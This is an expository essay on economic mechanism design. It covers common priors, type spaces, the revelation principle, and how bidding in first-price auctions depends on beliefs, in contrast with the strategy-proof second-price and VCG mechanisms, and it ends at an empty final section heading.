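# Strategy-proof mechanisms without a common prior, and how small changes make truth-telling the only equilibrium

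## Bidders, beliefs and the common prior

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people report or bid into an outcome and payments. Examples include auctions, voting procedures and the schemes cities use to assign pupils to schools. A mechanism is strategy-proof if each participant does at least as well by reporting the truth as by reporting anything else, whatever the others do. Mechanism design, the branch of game theory that looks for rules that produce a desired result, has mostly worked with the weaker requirement that truth-telling be best on average, given what the participants believe about one another. Theorists usually calculate that average from a common prior, a single probability distribution over everyone's private information that the designer and all the participants know.

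Strategy-proof mechanisms do not need a common prior. But a mechanism in which telling the truth is always a best choice can still have equilibria in which people lie. Sometimes a small change in the rules removes these equilibria. An auction with two bidders is enough to introduce the terms.

### One good and two bidders

A seller has one painting, and two people, Ann and Bob, want it. Ann's value, v, is the most she would pay. Values here are private, which means that nothing Bob knows would change what the painting is worth to Ann. If they were bidding for an oil field that Bob had surveyed, his information would change its worth to her, and economists would call the values interdependent. Ann's payoff is v − p if she gets the painting at price p, and zero if she doesn't get it and pays nothing.

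The seller picks the mechanism. In a first-price auction, both bidders submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the loser's bid instead. Either auction may have a reserve price, and the seller keeps the painting if both bids are below it. In a direct mechanism, each bidder reports a value, and the rules determine who gets the painting and what each bidder pays. Ann's value is her payoff type, the part of her private information that affects payoffs.

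Sometimes a bidder can choose without thinking about her rival. Write u(a, b) for Ann's payoff when she takes action a and Bob takes action b. Action a weakly dominates a′ if u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) for every b, with a strict inequality for at least one b. It strictly dominates a′ if u(a, b) > u(a′, b) for every b. In many mechanisms no action dominates all the others. A bidder in a first-price auction wants to bid just above her rival, so her best bid depends on her belief, the probabilities she assigns to what he might do.

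### Types and type spaces

Bob's bid depends on his value and on what he expects Ann to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to do. Ann has a first-order expectation about Bob's payoffs, a second-order expectation about his first-order expectation, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of such games up to that time.

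His solution was to gather everything private about a player into one object, the player's type. In his example, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Before either firm moves, two chance events fix the firms' costs and finances, and two more fix how much each firm learns about its competitor. Each firm observes only its own costs and its own information, and that pair is its type. A type therefore includes both a payoff type and a belief, so two types of Ann can have the same value but different beliefs about Bob. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, describe an auction model of this kind by Hanming Fang and Stephen Morris, in which each bidder sees her own value and a noisy signal of her rival's.

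A type space lists the possible types of each player and attaches to each type a belief about the types of the others. Suppose Ann and Bob each value the painting at either 40 or 100, and each, whatever their own value, assigns probability 0.8 to the other having the same value. If Ann's value is 40, she assigns probability 0.8 to Bob's value being 40, in which case he assigns 0.8 to hers being 40. She assigns probability 0.2 to his value being 100, in which case he assigns only 0.2 to hers being 40. The same reasoning gives their beliefs at every higher order, so this short description determines the whole infinite sequence of beliefs about beliefs.

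A strategy now gives a bid for each of a bidder's types. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which every type's bid maximises that type's expected payoff, under that type's own belief, given the other bidder's strategy. This definition does not require different bidders' beliefs to be consistent with each other. Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi that each type could be treated as a separate player, with a lottery deciding afterwards which of them take part. Harsanyi noted that this works even when the beliefs are inconsistent. In *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, Kojevnikov and Song (2025) study when such equilibria exist.

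### Degrees of truthfulness

A direct mechanism is incentive compatible when participants have reason to report truthfully, and this condition comes in several strengths. Let U(r, s; v, w) be Ann's payoff when she reports r, Bob reports s, and their true payoff types are v and w. With private values, w does not affect Ann's payoff, but it will when values are interdependent. The table lists the conditions for Ann from strongest to weakest, and Bob's are the same with the roles exchanged.

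| Condition | Inequality | Must hold for |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly strategy-proof | U(v, s; v, w) > U(r, s; v, w) | all v, w and s, and every r other than v |
| Strategy-proof | U(v, s; v, w) ≥ U(r, s; v, w) | all v, w, s and r |
| Ex post incentive compatible | U(v, w; v, w) ≥ U(r, w; v, w) | all v, w and r |
| Bayesian incentive compatible | E[U(v, w; v, w)] ≥ E[U(r, w; v, w)] | all r and every type of Ann's, with E the average over w under that type's belief |

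Each condition implies the one below it. Strategy-proofness covers every report Bob could make, including the truthful one, which is the only one the ex post condition covers. The ex post inequality holds for each w, so it also holds on average over w, whatever probabilities Ann assigns to each w.

Going back up the table is harder, because Bayesian incentive compatibility under one belief implies little about incentive compatibility under another. If it holds under every belief, it holds under each belief that puts all its weight on a single w, and for a given direct mechanism that is exactly the ex post condition. With private values, w affects Ann's payoff only through Bob's report, and Bob can report only his possible values, so ex post incentive compatibility and strategy-proofness coincide. *Robust mechanism design* (2005), an earlier paper by Bergemann and Morris, gives the equivalence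 in general form.

### The revelation principle

A designer could choose among auctions with any number of rounds and any kind of bid, but by the revelation principle, she need only consider truthful direct mechanisms to know what is achievable. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, she can build a direct mechanism in which the bidders report their types and the rules place the bids that the equilibrium strategies prescribe for those types. If Ann misreports her type, the rules place the bid that another of her types would have made. She could have made that bid in the original auction, and because her strategy was part of an equilibrium, doing so would not have benefited her. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, with the same outcome.

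The result guarantees that a truthful equilibrium exists, but not that every equilibrium is truthful. Whitmeyer (2026) shows this with a small game in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*. Two agents each have a private fact, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each reports 0 or 1. Both get a payoff of 0 if they both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Truth-telling is an equilibrium, but so is lying by both. The lying equilibrium is equally stable, since an agent who switches to honesty alone gets −1 instead of 0.

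Whitmeyer then adds a third message, C, whose payoffs make it strictly better than lying whatever the other agent does. Once neither agent lies, telling the truth is strictly better than C, so the only equilibrium is the truthful one. No direct mechanism can achieve this, because it has only as many reports as types and so cannot include C. Whitmeyer concludes that the revelation principle holds across all environments only for a designer who judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium, and he calls it a principle of optimism.

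A designer without that optimism wants full implementation, in which every equilibrium gives the intended outcome. Whitmeyer proves that with private values, independent types and money payments of unlimited size, a designer can use a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful to get arbitrarily close to the payoff from any equilibrium of any mechanism. The direct mechanism includes an extra payment that averages out to zero for an agent whose rivals are honest and rules out equilibria in which they are not. The formula for that payment contains the prior probability of each report, so only a designer who knows the prior can write it down.

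### The common prior

So far we have taken each type's belief as given. Harsanyi derived these beliefs by supposing that, before play begins, chance draws everyone's type from a single joint distribution, which he called R* and which all the players know. Each player sees only his own type and uses Bayes' rule to work out the probabilities of the others' types. The situation is like poker, where the players know the deck and the rules but not one another's cards.

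The beliefs in the painting example come from such a lottery. Both values are 40 with probability 0.4, both are 100 with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. A bidder with value 40 then believes the other has the same value with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, as before.

Some sets of beliefs fail this test. Suppose Ann still thinks the two values tend to go together, with her 0.8, while Bob thinks they are unrelated and always puts 0.5 on each of hers. Let x be the prior probability that both values are 40. When Ann's value is 40, she thinks Bob's is four times as likely to be 40 as 100, so "Ann 40, Bob 100" has probability x/4. When Bob's value is 100, he thinks Ann's is equally likely to be 40 or 100, so "both 100" also has probability x/4. When Ann's value is 100, she thinks Bob's is four times as likely to be 100 as 40, so "Ann 100, Bob 40" has probability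 x/16. When Bob's value is 40, he thinks Ann's is equally likely to be 40 or 100, so x = x/16 and x must be zero. Every case then has probability zero, so no common prior exists. Harsanyi called games like this inconsistent.

A designer who knows the prior can calculate the equilibrium bids, the expected revenue of each set of rules, and the reserve price that brings in the most, none of which she could calculate without it. Suppose bidders in a second-price auction bid truthfully, and a bidder buys at a price equal to her value. With a reserve of 40, the seller gets 100 when both values are 100 and 40 otherwise, so her expected revenue under the prior above is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64. With a reserve of 100, she sells only if at least one value is 100, and her expected revenue is 60, so the low reserve is better. If the two values are instead independent, each still as likely to be 40 as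 100, the low reserve brings in 55 on average and the high one 75. The high reserve is now better, even though each bidder's own value has the same distribution in both cases.

The usual defence of the common prior, often called the Harsanyi doctrine, is that rational people differ in their beliefs only because they have had different information. If Ann and Bob disagree, one of them has seen something the other hasn't, and a model that includes what each has seen can give them both the same prior. Harsanyi recommended consistent models, those with a common prior, unless the situation gave special reasons against them, and he showed that the common prior, where it exists, is essentially unique. In his textbook *Game Theory* (1991), quoted in yyasuda's blog note *bayesian games* (2010), Roger Myerson writes that consistent models are popular partly because they are simpler to define.

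In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists let people differ in their tastes but not in their prior probabilities. Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, the standard foundation for both, derives each person's utilities and probabilities from that person's own choices, and nobody thinks two people must share a utility function. Morris thought the most compelling objection to the common prior might be a reductio. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior cannot disagree about the probability of an event if their estimates are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on), yet apparently rational people openly disagree all the time.

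The lottery is also awkward because, read literally, it requires each player to exist before finding out who he is. Harsanyi admitted this but thought it did little harm as long as players choose after learning their types. The informational defence also seems weakest where auctions are most interesting. When a painting comes up for sale only once, the bidders have little shared evidence from which a common prior could have come. Giving up the assumption need not make the theory empty. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in rejecting the complaint that anything can happen without it.

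### Three assumptions in one

People often use "common prior" to cover three separate claims: that everyone's beliefs can be derived from a single distribution, that the bidders know this distribution, and that the designer knows it.

A common prior can exist without the bidders knowing it, since the lottery above could reproduce Ann's and Bob's beliefs even if neither had heard of it. Knowing the prior lets them predict each other. Ann needs only her own belief to find her best reply to a given strategy of Bob's, but to work out which strategy he will use, she also needs to know his beliefs and his beliefs about hers.

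Even when the bidders share a prior, the designer may not know it. Two dealers may have bid against each other for twenty years, while the auctioneer arrived last week. Whitmeyer gives an example of why this can matter. Bob's type is 0 or 1, and so is the outcome. Ann and the designer want the outcome to match Bob's type, while Bob wants outcome 0 whatever his type is. Ann knows which type is more likely, and the designer doesn't. If the designer lets Ann choose, Ann picks the likelier outcome, and the designer benefits from Ann's knowledge. A truthful direct mechanism cannot achieve this, because Ann has no type to report and both types of Bob would push for 0. Ann's knowledge of the prior is private information from the designer's point of view, but the mechanism collects only reports of types. Whitmeyer shows that, with at least two agents who each have at least two types, the revelation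 principle can hold in every environment only if the designer knows the agents' prior.

Harsanyi imagined an outside observer who has exactly the information that all the players share, and who can state the joint distribution of types without knowing anyone's actual type. Bayesian mechanism design usually makes the strong assumption that the seller knows what this observer knows.

### Wilson's critique

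The economist Robert Wilson made the best-known complaint about such assumptions in 1987, in *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*. He granted that game theory is good at analyzing the consequences of trading rules, which may really be common knowledge among traders. But he called it deficient when it treats other things as common knowledge too, such as one agent's probability assessment of another's preferences or information. He expected progress to depend on "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge" that useful analysis requires.

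One response was to ask for simpler rules. Bergemann and Morris note that Wilson wanted trading rules that do not rely on the traders' probability assessments, and that Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin later looked for "detail-free" auctions, whose rules do not refer to the distribution of the bidders' information. Bergemann and Morris prefer to change the model. They use Harsanyi's point that assuming less common knowledge requires a larger type space, and ask whether a designer who faces a large enough type space would choose a simple rule without being required to.

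Small type spaces can hide strong assumptions. In a 2018 talk, *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, Morris complained that economists had taken Harsanyi's framework, which can represent any uncertainty, and gone back to its simplest cases. If Bob's value is independent of Ann's, for example, every type of Ann has the same belief about Bob, and Bob knows exactly what that belief is. A rule designed for such a model may fail once Ann hears a rumor about Bob.

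The first remaining question is whether truth-telling is a best choice under any belief the bidders might hold, including beliefs that no common prior could produce. If it is, the second question is whether the same rules also allow an equilibrium in which the bidders lie.

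## How bids in a first-price auction depend on beliefs about rivals

The winner of a first-price auction pays her own bid, so a bidder never gains by bidding her full value, whatever she believes about her rivals. To gain, she has to bid less, and how much less depends on what she thinks her rivals will do. The format is still common, and major online platforms use it to sell advertising space, as Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*.

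### The equilibrium for uniform values

Suppose n bidders have independent private values, each uniform between 0 and 1, and everyone knows this. Each bidder cares only about her expected payoff. Then everyone bidding (n − 1)/n of their value is an equilibrium. *Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in the First-Price Auction* (2025), a set of Brown University lecture notes, proves this as follows.

1. Take a bidder, Ann, with value v, and suppose that each of her n − 1 rivals bids (n − 1)/n of their own value.
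2. If Ann bids z, she beats a rival whose value is w when (n − 1)w/n ≤ z, which means w ≤ nz/(n − 1).
3. Because w is uniform, this happens with probability nz/(n − 1). Because the values are independent, she beats all her rivals with probability (nz/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹.
4. Her expected payoff is (nz/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹(v − z).
5. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives (n − 1)(v − z) = z, so her best bid is z = (n − 1)v/n.

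With two bidders, each bids half their value, and with ten bidders each bids 90% of it.

Step 3 uses Ann's own belief that values are uniformly distributed and independent. Step 1 also relies on the common prior for her rivals' beliefs, because they have a reason to bid (n − 1)/n of their values only if they too think that everyone's value is uniform and expect everyone else to follow the same rule.

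For any other distribution the bid changes. Let F(x) be the probability that a rival's value is below x. Rasmusen (2006), in *Auctions*, a textbook chapter, derives the equilibrium bid from F, and the result is

b(v) = v − ∫₀ᵛ F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx / F(v)ⁿ⁻¹.

For two bidders and F(x) = x, the bid is again v/2. If F(x) = x², so that low values are rarer, the bid rises to 2v/3. Rasmusen warns that this equilibrium is less robust to mistakes in the model's assumptions than the equilibrium of a second-price auction, where a bidder does best to bid her value whatever she believes about her rivals.

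### When Ann is wrong about Bob

Suppose Ann values the item at 0.8 and her only rival, Bob, bids half his value. If Ann believes that Bob's value is uniform on [0, 1], she expects his bid to be uniform on [0, 0.5]. A bid of z wins with probability 2z, and her expected payoff, 2z(0.8 − z), is highest at z = 0.4.

Now suppose she believes that Bob's value is uniform on [0, 0.4]. She expects his bid to be uniform on [0, 0.2], so a bid of z ≤ 0.2 wins with probability 5z. Her expected payoff, 5z(0.8 − z), increases up to z = 0.2, where she is certain to win. Bidding more would only raise the price she pays, so she bids 0.2. If Bob's value is in fact 0.5, he bids 0.25 and wins, although the painting is worth 0.3 more to Ann.

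The table adds a third case, in which Ann overestimates Bob. Its last column gives her average payoff if Bob's value is really uniform on [0, 1].

| Ann believes Bob's value is uniform on | Her best bid | Payoff she expects | Average payoff she actually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| [0, 0.4] | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| [0.6, 1] | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If Ann underestimates Bob, she loses a quarter of her payoff, and Bob wins the painting when his value is between 0.4 and 0.8, even though she values it more. Overestimating him reduces her payoff much less, but she then wins the painting even when his value is above 0.8, and so higher than hers.

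The revelation principle doesn't remove this dependence on beliefs. The corresponding direct mechanism gives the painting to whoever reports the higher value and charges the winner half their report, which is Bayesian incentive compatible under the uniform prior. But if Ann thinks Bob's value is at most 0.4 and that he reports it truthfully, she will report 0.4 instead of her true value of 0.8, which is equivalent to bidding 0.2 in the first-price auction.

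The example also assumes that Bob bids half his value, but his bid depends on his own beliefs. If he knew Ann's beliefs about him, he would know that she never bids above 0.2, and with a value of 0.5 he would bid just over 0.2 instead of 0.25. If Ann expected this, she would bid a little more.

Bidders who disagree about each other's values can still be in equilibrium if each correctly predicts how the others would bid at each value. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) studies a model in which every bidder has a separate distribution in mind for each rival's value, with a common prior as a special case. With continuous distributions and a finite list of allowed bids, an equilibrium always exists. But computing even an approximate one is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game, which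 computer scientists widely believe has no fast general method. The difficulty comes from having many bidders, and the paper gives a fast algorithm for a fixed number of bidders and bids when the distributions are suitably smooth.

A common prior does not always make equilibrium analysis easier. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2025) show that when bidders share a prior over correlated values, and there are finitely many values and bids, even deciding whether an equilibrium without randomised bids exists is NP-hard, so a fast general method is very unlikely.

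### Bidders with private information about each other

Beliefs can cause problems even when nobody is mistaken. *Multidimensional private value auctions* (Fang and Morris, 2006) analyses the model mentioned earlier, in which two bidders have independent private values and each sees a noisy signal of the other's value. The signal is either L, which suggests a low value, or H, which suggests a high one. A construction firm, for example, may have noticed how stretched a competitor's capacity is. The bidders share a common prior, but neither knows which signal the other has seen.

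Under revenue equivalence, first-price and second-price auctions earn the seller the same amount on average when bidders are alike, have independent private values and know nothing about each other beyond the prior. Fang and Morris show that this breaks down once bidders also receive signals about each other's values. Suppose each value is 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, and each signal is right with probability 0.75. Under their formulas for the first-price auction, a bidder with value 0 bids 0. A bidder with value 1 randomises, since a rival could narrowly outbid any predictable bid. She bids between 0 and 0.2 if her signal is L, and between 0.2 and 0.74 if it is H. The seller earns 0.4125 on average, compared with 0.5625 in a second-price auction, where bidders ignore their signals.

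In this two-value model, the second-price auction earns more than the first-price auction when the signals are informative but imperfect. The two earn the same when the signals are uninformative or perfect.

Correlation between values alone would not have had this effect. In the example where Ann and Bob value the painting at 40 or 100, each type's belief follows from its value, and the seller expects 64 from either format. A bidder with value 100 expects to gain 0.2 × 60 = 12 in either auction. Fang and Morris get their result by letting bidders with the same value hold different beliefs about their rival. They caution that the equal revenue in the example is not general, since with continuous, positively correlated values the second-price auction generally earns at least as much as the first-price auction.

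With three possible values, the painting can go to the bidder who values it less. Fang and Morris give an example where the values 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely and each bidder sees a signal, L or H, about her rival's value. The signal is L with probability 0.9 if the rival's value is 0, 0.1 if it is 1, and 0.05 if it is 2. A bidder with value 2 who sees L thinks her rival is probably weak and bids less than 0.017. A bidder with value 1 who sees H expects strong competition and bids more than that, up to about 0.74. When these two bidders meet, the one with value 1 wins. This happens in only about 2% of auctions, but it happens even though both bidders reason correctly from a shared prior.

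The first-price auction can also earn more than the second-price auction. Suppose two bidders' values are uniform on [0, 1], each learns whether the other's value is above or below one half, and both know that they have learned this. If the two values fall in the same half, the formats earn the same. If they fall in different halves, a strong bidder faces a weak one, and the first-price auction earns more. The second-price auction therefore has no general advantage in revenue, even though with private values and truthful bidding it always gives the good to the bidder who values it most.

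If one bidder's signal is more accurate than the other's in the two-value model, the first-price auction has no equilibrium for almost all values and probabilities. Fang and Morris let each bidder pay to learn whether the rival's value is above one half. Before subtracting the price of the information, each bidder's expected payoff is 0.167 if neither buys it and 0.133 if both do. If only one buys, that bidder gets 0.179 and the other gets 0.121. When the price is low enough, both buy and end up worse off than if neither had. In a second-price auction with private values, the same information is worth nothing.

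### How little a first-price auction can earn

A seller who knows how values are distributed may not know what the bidders know about them. In *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris fixed the distribution of values and asked what could happen under every possible arrangement of the bidders' signals. Their simplest example has two bidders and a good that is worth the same to both, with the common value v uniform on [0, 1]. The question is how much of the average value, 1/2, the seller receives.

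If both bidders have the same information, they bid the price up to the good's expected value given that information, and the seller's expected revenue is the full 1/2. If one bidder knows v and the other knows nothing, it is 1/3. In the worst case for the seller, each bidder receives an independent signal, and v equals the higher of the two. Each then bids a third of their signal, so the winning bid is v/3 and the seller's expected revenue is 1/6.

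No arrangement of signals can push revenue below 1/6, because if winning bids were any lower, somebody would want to raise theirs. Suppose the winning bid is β(v) and each bidder wins half the time. Ann considers a new plan, in which she bids β(w) whenever she would have bid less. She would then win every time v is below w, instead of half the time, but she would pay β(w). This is no improvement for her only if

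β(w) ≥ (1/2w) ∫₀ʷ (v + β(v)) dv.

The lowest β that satisfies this for every w is β(v) = v/3, which averages 1/6. The full argument does not need the assumption that the bidders win equally often.

Bergemann and colleagues extend the bound to any distribution of values, including cases where the good is worth different amounts to different bidders. For two bidders with independent uniform values, their formula gives a minimum revenue of about 0.096, compared with 1/3 in the textbook case where each bidder knows only their own value. The minimum is so low because it allows for bidders who are unsure of their own values. The seller can also receive the entire surplus of 2/3 if the bidders know roughly how high the highest value is but not who has it. In another of their examples, each bidder sees only the other's value, and the bidder who values the good less always wins. The range of outcomes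 is much narrower if bidders know their own values.

The floor protects a seller who doesn't know the bidders' signals. It doesn't protect against beliefs like Ann's in the painting example, because it assumes that bidders share a prior over values and are in equilibrium. Ann gave zero probability to Bob's actual value, 0.5, which she couldn't have done with a correct prior.

Other mechanisms can guarantee more revenue than the first-price auction. *Robust Mechanisms Under Common Valuation* (Du, 2016) presents one for a common-value good. Each buyer names a demand between 0 and 1, and a higher demand brings a better chance of receiving the good. Buyers pay an amount that depends only on their own demand, whether or not they receive the good. As the number of buyers grows, the revenue this mechanism guarantees approaches the full value of the good, unlike the first-price auction's guarantee.

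### A single equilibrium

Although bids in a first-price auction depend on beliefs about rivals, the auction usually has only one equilibrium. Maskin and Riley (2003), in *Uniqueness of equilibrium in sealed high-bid auctions*, prove this for two risk-neutral or risk-averse bidders whose private values are drawn independently from bounded distributions, if each bidder has a positive chance of having the lowest possible value. A reserve price slightly above the lowest possible value ensures that this condition holds. For more than two bidders, they also require that all the distributions have the same upper limit, that bidders with the same value have the same preferences, and that risk aversion does not increase with value.

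The proof supposes there are two equilibria with different highest bids. In the one with the higher top bid, each bidder is less likely to bid below any given amount near the top. The best-reply conditions imply that the gap between the logarithms of these probabilities in the two equilibria widens as bids fall. But at the lowest winning bid, the distributions of values fix the probabilities, so they must be the same in both equilibria, and the two equilibria therefore cannot both exist.

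Maskin and Riley assume that nobody bids more than their value, which would be a dominated choice, and their result covers only bids that have a chance of winning. For example, if one bidder's value is uniform on [0, 1] and the other's on [3, 4], the stronger bidder always bids 1, so it makes no difference whether the weaker one bids its value v or v².

Uniqueness has also been proved under other conditions. *Uniqueness of the equilibrium in first-price auctions* (Lebrun, 2006) allows bidders with different distributions, and requires only that the logarithm of each distribution function be strictly concave at the highest of the distributions' lower limits. *Uniqueness in symmetric first-price auctions with affiliation* (McAdams, 2007) allows interdependent values and a form of positive correlation between bidders' types, but only for bidders who are alike and for equilibria in which higher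 types bid more.

All of these theorems take the bidders' beliefs as given. If the prior changes, so does the unique equilibrium, as the bids of v/2 and 2v/3 show. By contrast, Escudé and Sinander (2020) point out in *Strictly strategy-proof auctions* that bidding one's value is weakly dominant in the second-price auction, but that the auction also has many other equilibria, in which the good can go to a bidder who does not value it most.

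## Why truthful bidding is best under every belief in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, Ann's bid determines whether she wins, but not the price she pays if she does. William Vickrey described this auction in 1961 and showed that a bidder can do no better than bidding her value, whatever her rivals bid. If everyone does so, the painting goes to the bidder who values it most. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions*, count the family of mechanisms that grew out of this idea among the pillars of mechanism design.

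### Vickrey's argument

Let v be Ann's value and r the highest rival bid, counting any reserve price as a rival bid. If Ann wins, she pays r, so her payoff is v − r. If she loses, it is zero. There are three cases.

- If r is below v, winning is worth v − r, which is more than zero. A bid of v wins. Any other bid above r wins at the same price, and a bid below r forfeits the gain.
- If r is above v, winning would cost her r − v. A bid of v loses, and so does any other bid below r. A bid above r wins at a loss.
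- If r equals v, she gets zero whether she wins or loses.

Suppose her value is 100. The table gives her payoff from three bids against four possible values of r.

| Ann's bid | r = 60 | r = 90 | r = 110 | r = 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 40 | 10 | −10 | 0 |

Bidding 80 earns less than bidding 100 only when r falls between 80 and 100, and bidding 120 earns less only when r falls between 100 and 120. For any other r, all three bids earn the same. Truthful bidding therefore weakly dominates every other bid but strictly dominates none of them, so the auction is strategy-proof but not strictly strategy-proof.

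### Averaging over beliefs

Write u(b, r) for Ann's payoff when she bids b and the highest rival bid is r. Vickrey's argument establishes that u(v, r) ≥ u(b, r) for every r and every b. Now suppose Ann has a belief, which assigns a probability p(r) to each r. Multiplying each inequality by p(r) and adding them up gives

Σ p(r) u(v, r) ≥ Σ p(r) u(b, r).

The two sides are her expected payoffs from bidding v and from bidding b. This step assumes nothing about p except that probabilities are never negative.

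If Ann assigns probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the four columns of the table, she expects to earn 16 from bidding 80, 19 from bidding 100 and 17 from bidding 120. Other probabilities would change these numbers and could produce a tie, but they could never make bidding 80 or 120 better than bidding 100. For example, if Ann is sure that r is 60, all three bids earn 40. Ties like this one make untruthful equilibria possible.

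Ann's belief therefore need not be correct, and Bob need not share it. She can think that he is a fool, bids at random, or is mistaken about her. When she wrongly thought Bob's value was at most 0.4, she earned 0.24 on average in the first-price auction instead of 0.32. In a second-price auction against a truthful Bob, she bids 0.8 with or without the mistake and earns 0.32 on average. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because truthful bidding gives her at least as much money at every r. She needs to know her own value, which is why the argument requires private values.

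A bidder doesn't even need probabilities to see that truthful bidding is best. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet analyse players who know which types the others could have but attach no likelihood to any of them. According to Novikov's survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a separate Soviet school, founded by Vladimir Burkov in Moscow in 1969, similarly represented a planner's uncertainty about subordinates by a set of possibilities without a distribution, and judged a plan by its worst case over that set.

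### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves family

Vickrey's argument also works for much more general decisions, such as how to divide several goods or whether to build a bridge. Each participant reports what every possible outcome is worth to them, and the rules select the outcome x with the highest total reported worth. Ann then receives a payment (negative if she has to pay) equal to

(total reported worth of x to everyone else) − h,

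where h can depend on the others' reports but not on hers.

Ann's payoff is the true worth of x to her, plus the reported worth of x to everyone else, minus h, which she cannot affect. If she reports truthfully, the rules maximise the sum of the first two terms. If she misreports, the rules maximise a different total, and the outcome they select cannot give her a higher payoff. This holds for every set of reports the others might make, true or false, so the mechanism is strategy-proof and the averaging argument applies unchanged.

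Edward Clarke's version sets h equal to the highest total the others could have reached without Ann, so she pays for the loss her presence causes them. With a single painting, the next-highest bidder would have won if the winner had not taken part, so the winner pays the second price.

With two goods the payments are less obvious. Suppose Carol would pay 100 for a matching pair of portraits and nothing for one alone. Ann wants only the left portrait, which is worth 60 to her, and Bob only the right one, worth 70 to him. The highest total value is 130, so Ann and Bob each get a portrait. Without Ann, Carol would get the pair, and the total value to the others would be 100. With Ann, that total is Bob's 70, so Ann pays the difference of 30. By the same calculation Bob pays 40. If Ann reports any value above 30, she still gets the portrait for 30. If she reports less than 30, Carol gets the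 pair and Ann misses out on a gain of 30.

Theodore Groves studied the general form with an arbitrary h. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet credit Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont with the converse, that when the range of possible preferences is rich enough, every strategy-proof mechanism that always selects the outcome with the highest total has payments of this form. A designer who wants both properties therefore has very little choice of payments, which will matter below.

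### From every belief back to every report

If truthful bidding does at least as well as any other bid against every rival report, it also does at least as well on average, whatever the bidder believes about those reports. The converse also holds, so a designer who cannot rule out any belief has to use a strategy-proof rule.

With private values, a mechanism that is Bayesian incentive compatible for every prior must be strategy-proof. Economists usually credit this result to Ledyard's *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* (1978) and a chapter he published in 1979. The 1978 paper started from a series of discouraging results, the best known of which is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It shows that any non-dictatorial voting rule with three or more possible outcomes sometimes gives someone a reason to misreport. Bayesian incentive compatibility seemed to offer a way around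 such results because it requires truth-telling to be best only on average, but Ledyard's result shows that this advantage is limited.

Suppose a mechanism is not strategy-proof. Then there is a case where Ann's value is v, Bob reports w, and Ann gains by reporting r instead of v. If Ann is certain that Bob's value is w and that he reports it, her expected gain from lying equals her gain in that case, so the mechanism is not Bayesian incentive compatible under that belief.

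Truthful reporting is not best under every belief in the direct version of the first-price auction, where the winner pays half their report. If Ann's value is 0.8 and she is certain that Bob's is 0.4, she does better to report just over 0.4.

Edalat and Hossein Ghorban (2018), in *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games*, prove the general result that strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium under every prior if and only if, at every combination of types, the resulting actions form a Nash equilibrium of the game the players would face if they knew each other's types. Such strategies are called an ex post equilibrium. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives a game that has no ex post equilibrium, although each of the games with known types has a Nash equilibrium. The first-price auction has none either. If Ann's value is 100, she wants to bid about 40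 when Bob's value is 40 and about 100 when his value is also 100, but she has to choose one bid without knowing his value.

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet reach strategy-proofness by another route, which holds the belief fixed and varies what the rivals do. Suppose Ann has one belief about Bob's type, and truth-telling must be best on average whatever strategy Bob follows. One strategy he might follow is to report s whatever his type. Ann's average over his types is then simply her payoff against s. Repeating this for every s gives strategy-proofness. A designer who knows exactly what Ann thinks of Bob's value, but has no idea how Ann expects him to behave, is therefore as constrained as one who knows nothing about her beliefs.

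### Every type space

The beliefs so far have been about values, but a type space also covers beliefs about beliefs. In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris allowed interdependent values and studied rules that fix one outcome for each combination of payoff types. They proved that truthful reporting under such a rule is Bayesian incentive compatible on every type space if and only if the rule is ex post incentive compatible.

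If truth-telling is best for Ann at each of Bob's payoff types, it is best on average over them, whatever probabilities she assigns. Her beliefs about his beliefs do not matter because the outcome depends only on payoff types. Conversely, if truth-telling is best for Ann under every belief, it is best when she is certain of Bob's payoff type, so it is best at each of his payoff types.

1. Fix one payoff type w for Bob.
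2. Construct a type space in which Ann has one type for each of her payoff types, and all of them are certain that Bob's payoff type is w.
3. Truth-telling has to be best for Ann on this type space. Since her expected payoff is just her payoff when Bob's type is w, this means that U(v, w; v, w) ≥ U(r, w; v, w) for every v and r.
4. Repeat this for every w, and then do the same for Bob.

Together, these inequalities are the ex post condition. With private values, ex post incentive compatibility is the same as strategy-proofness, so the theorem gives Ledyard's conclusion for a much larger set of beliefs. With interdependent values, the theorem gives only ex post incentive compatibility, which is weaker than strategy-proofness.

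### How much the common prior matters

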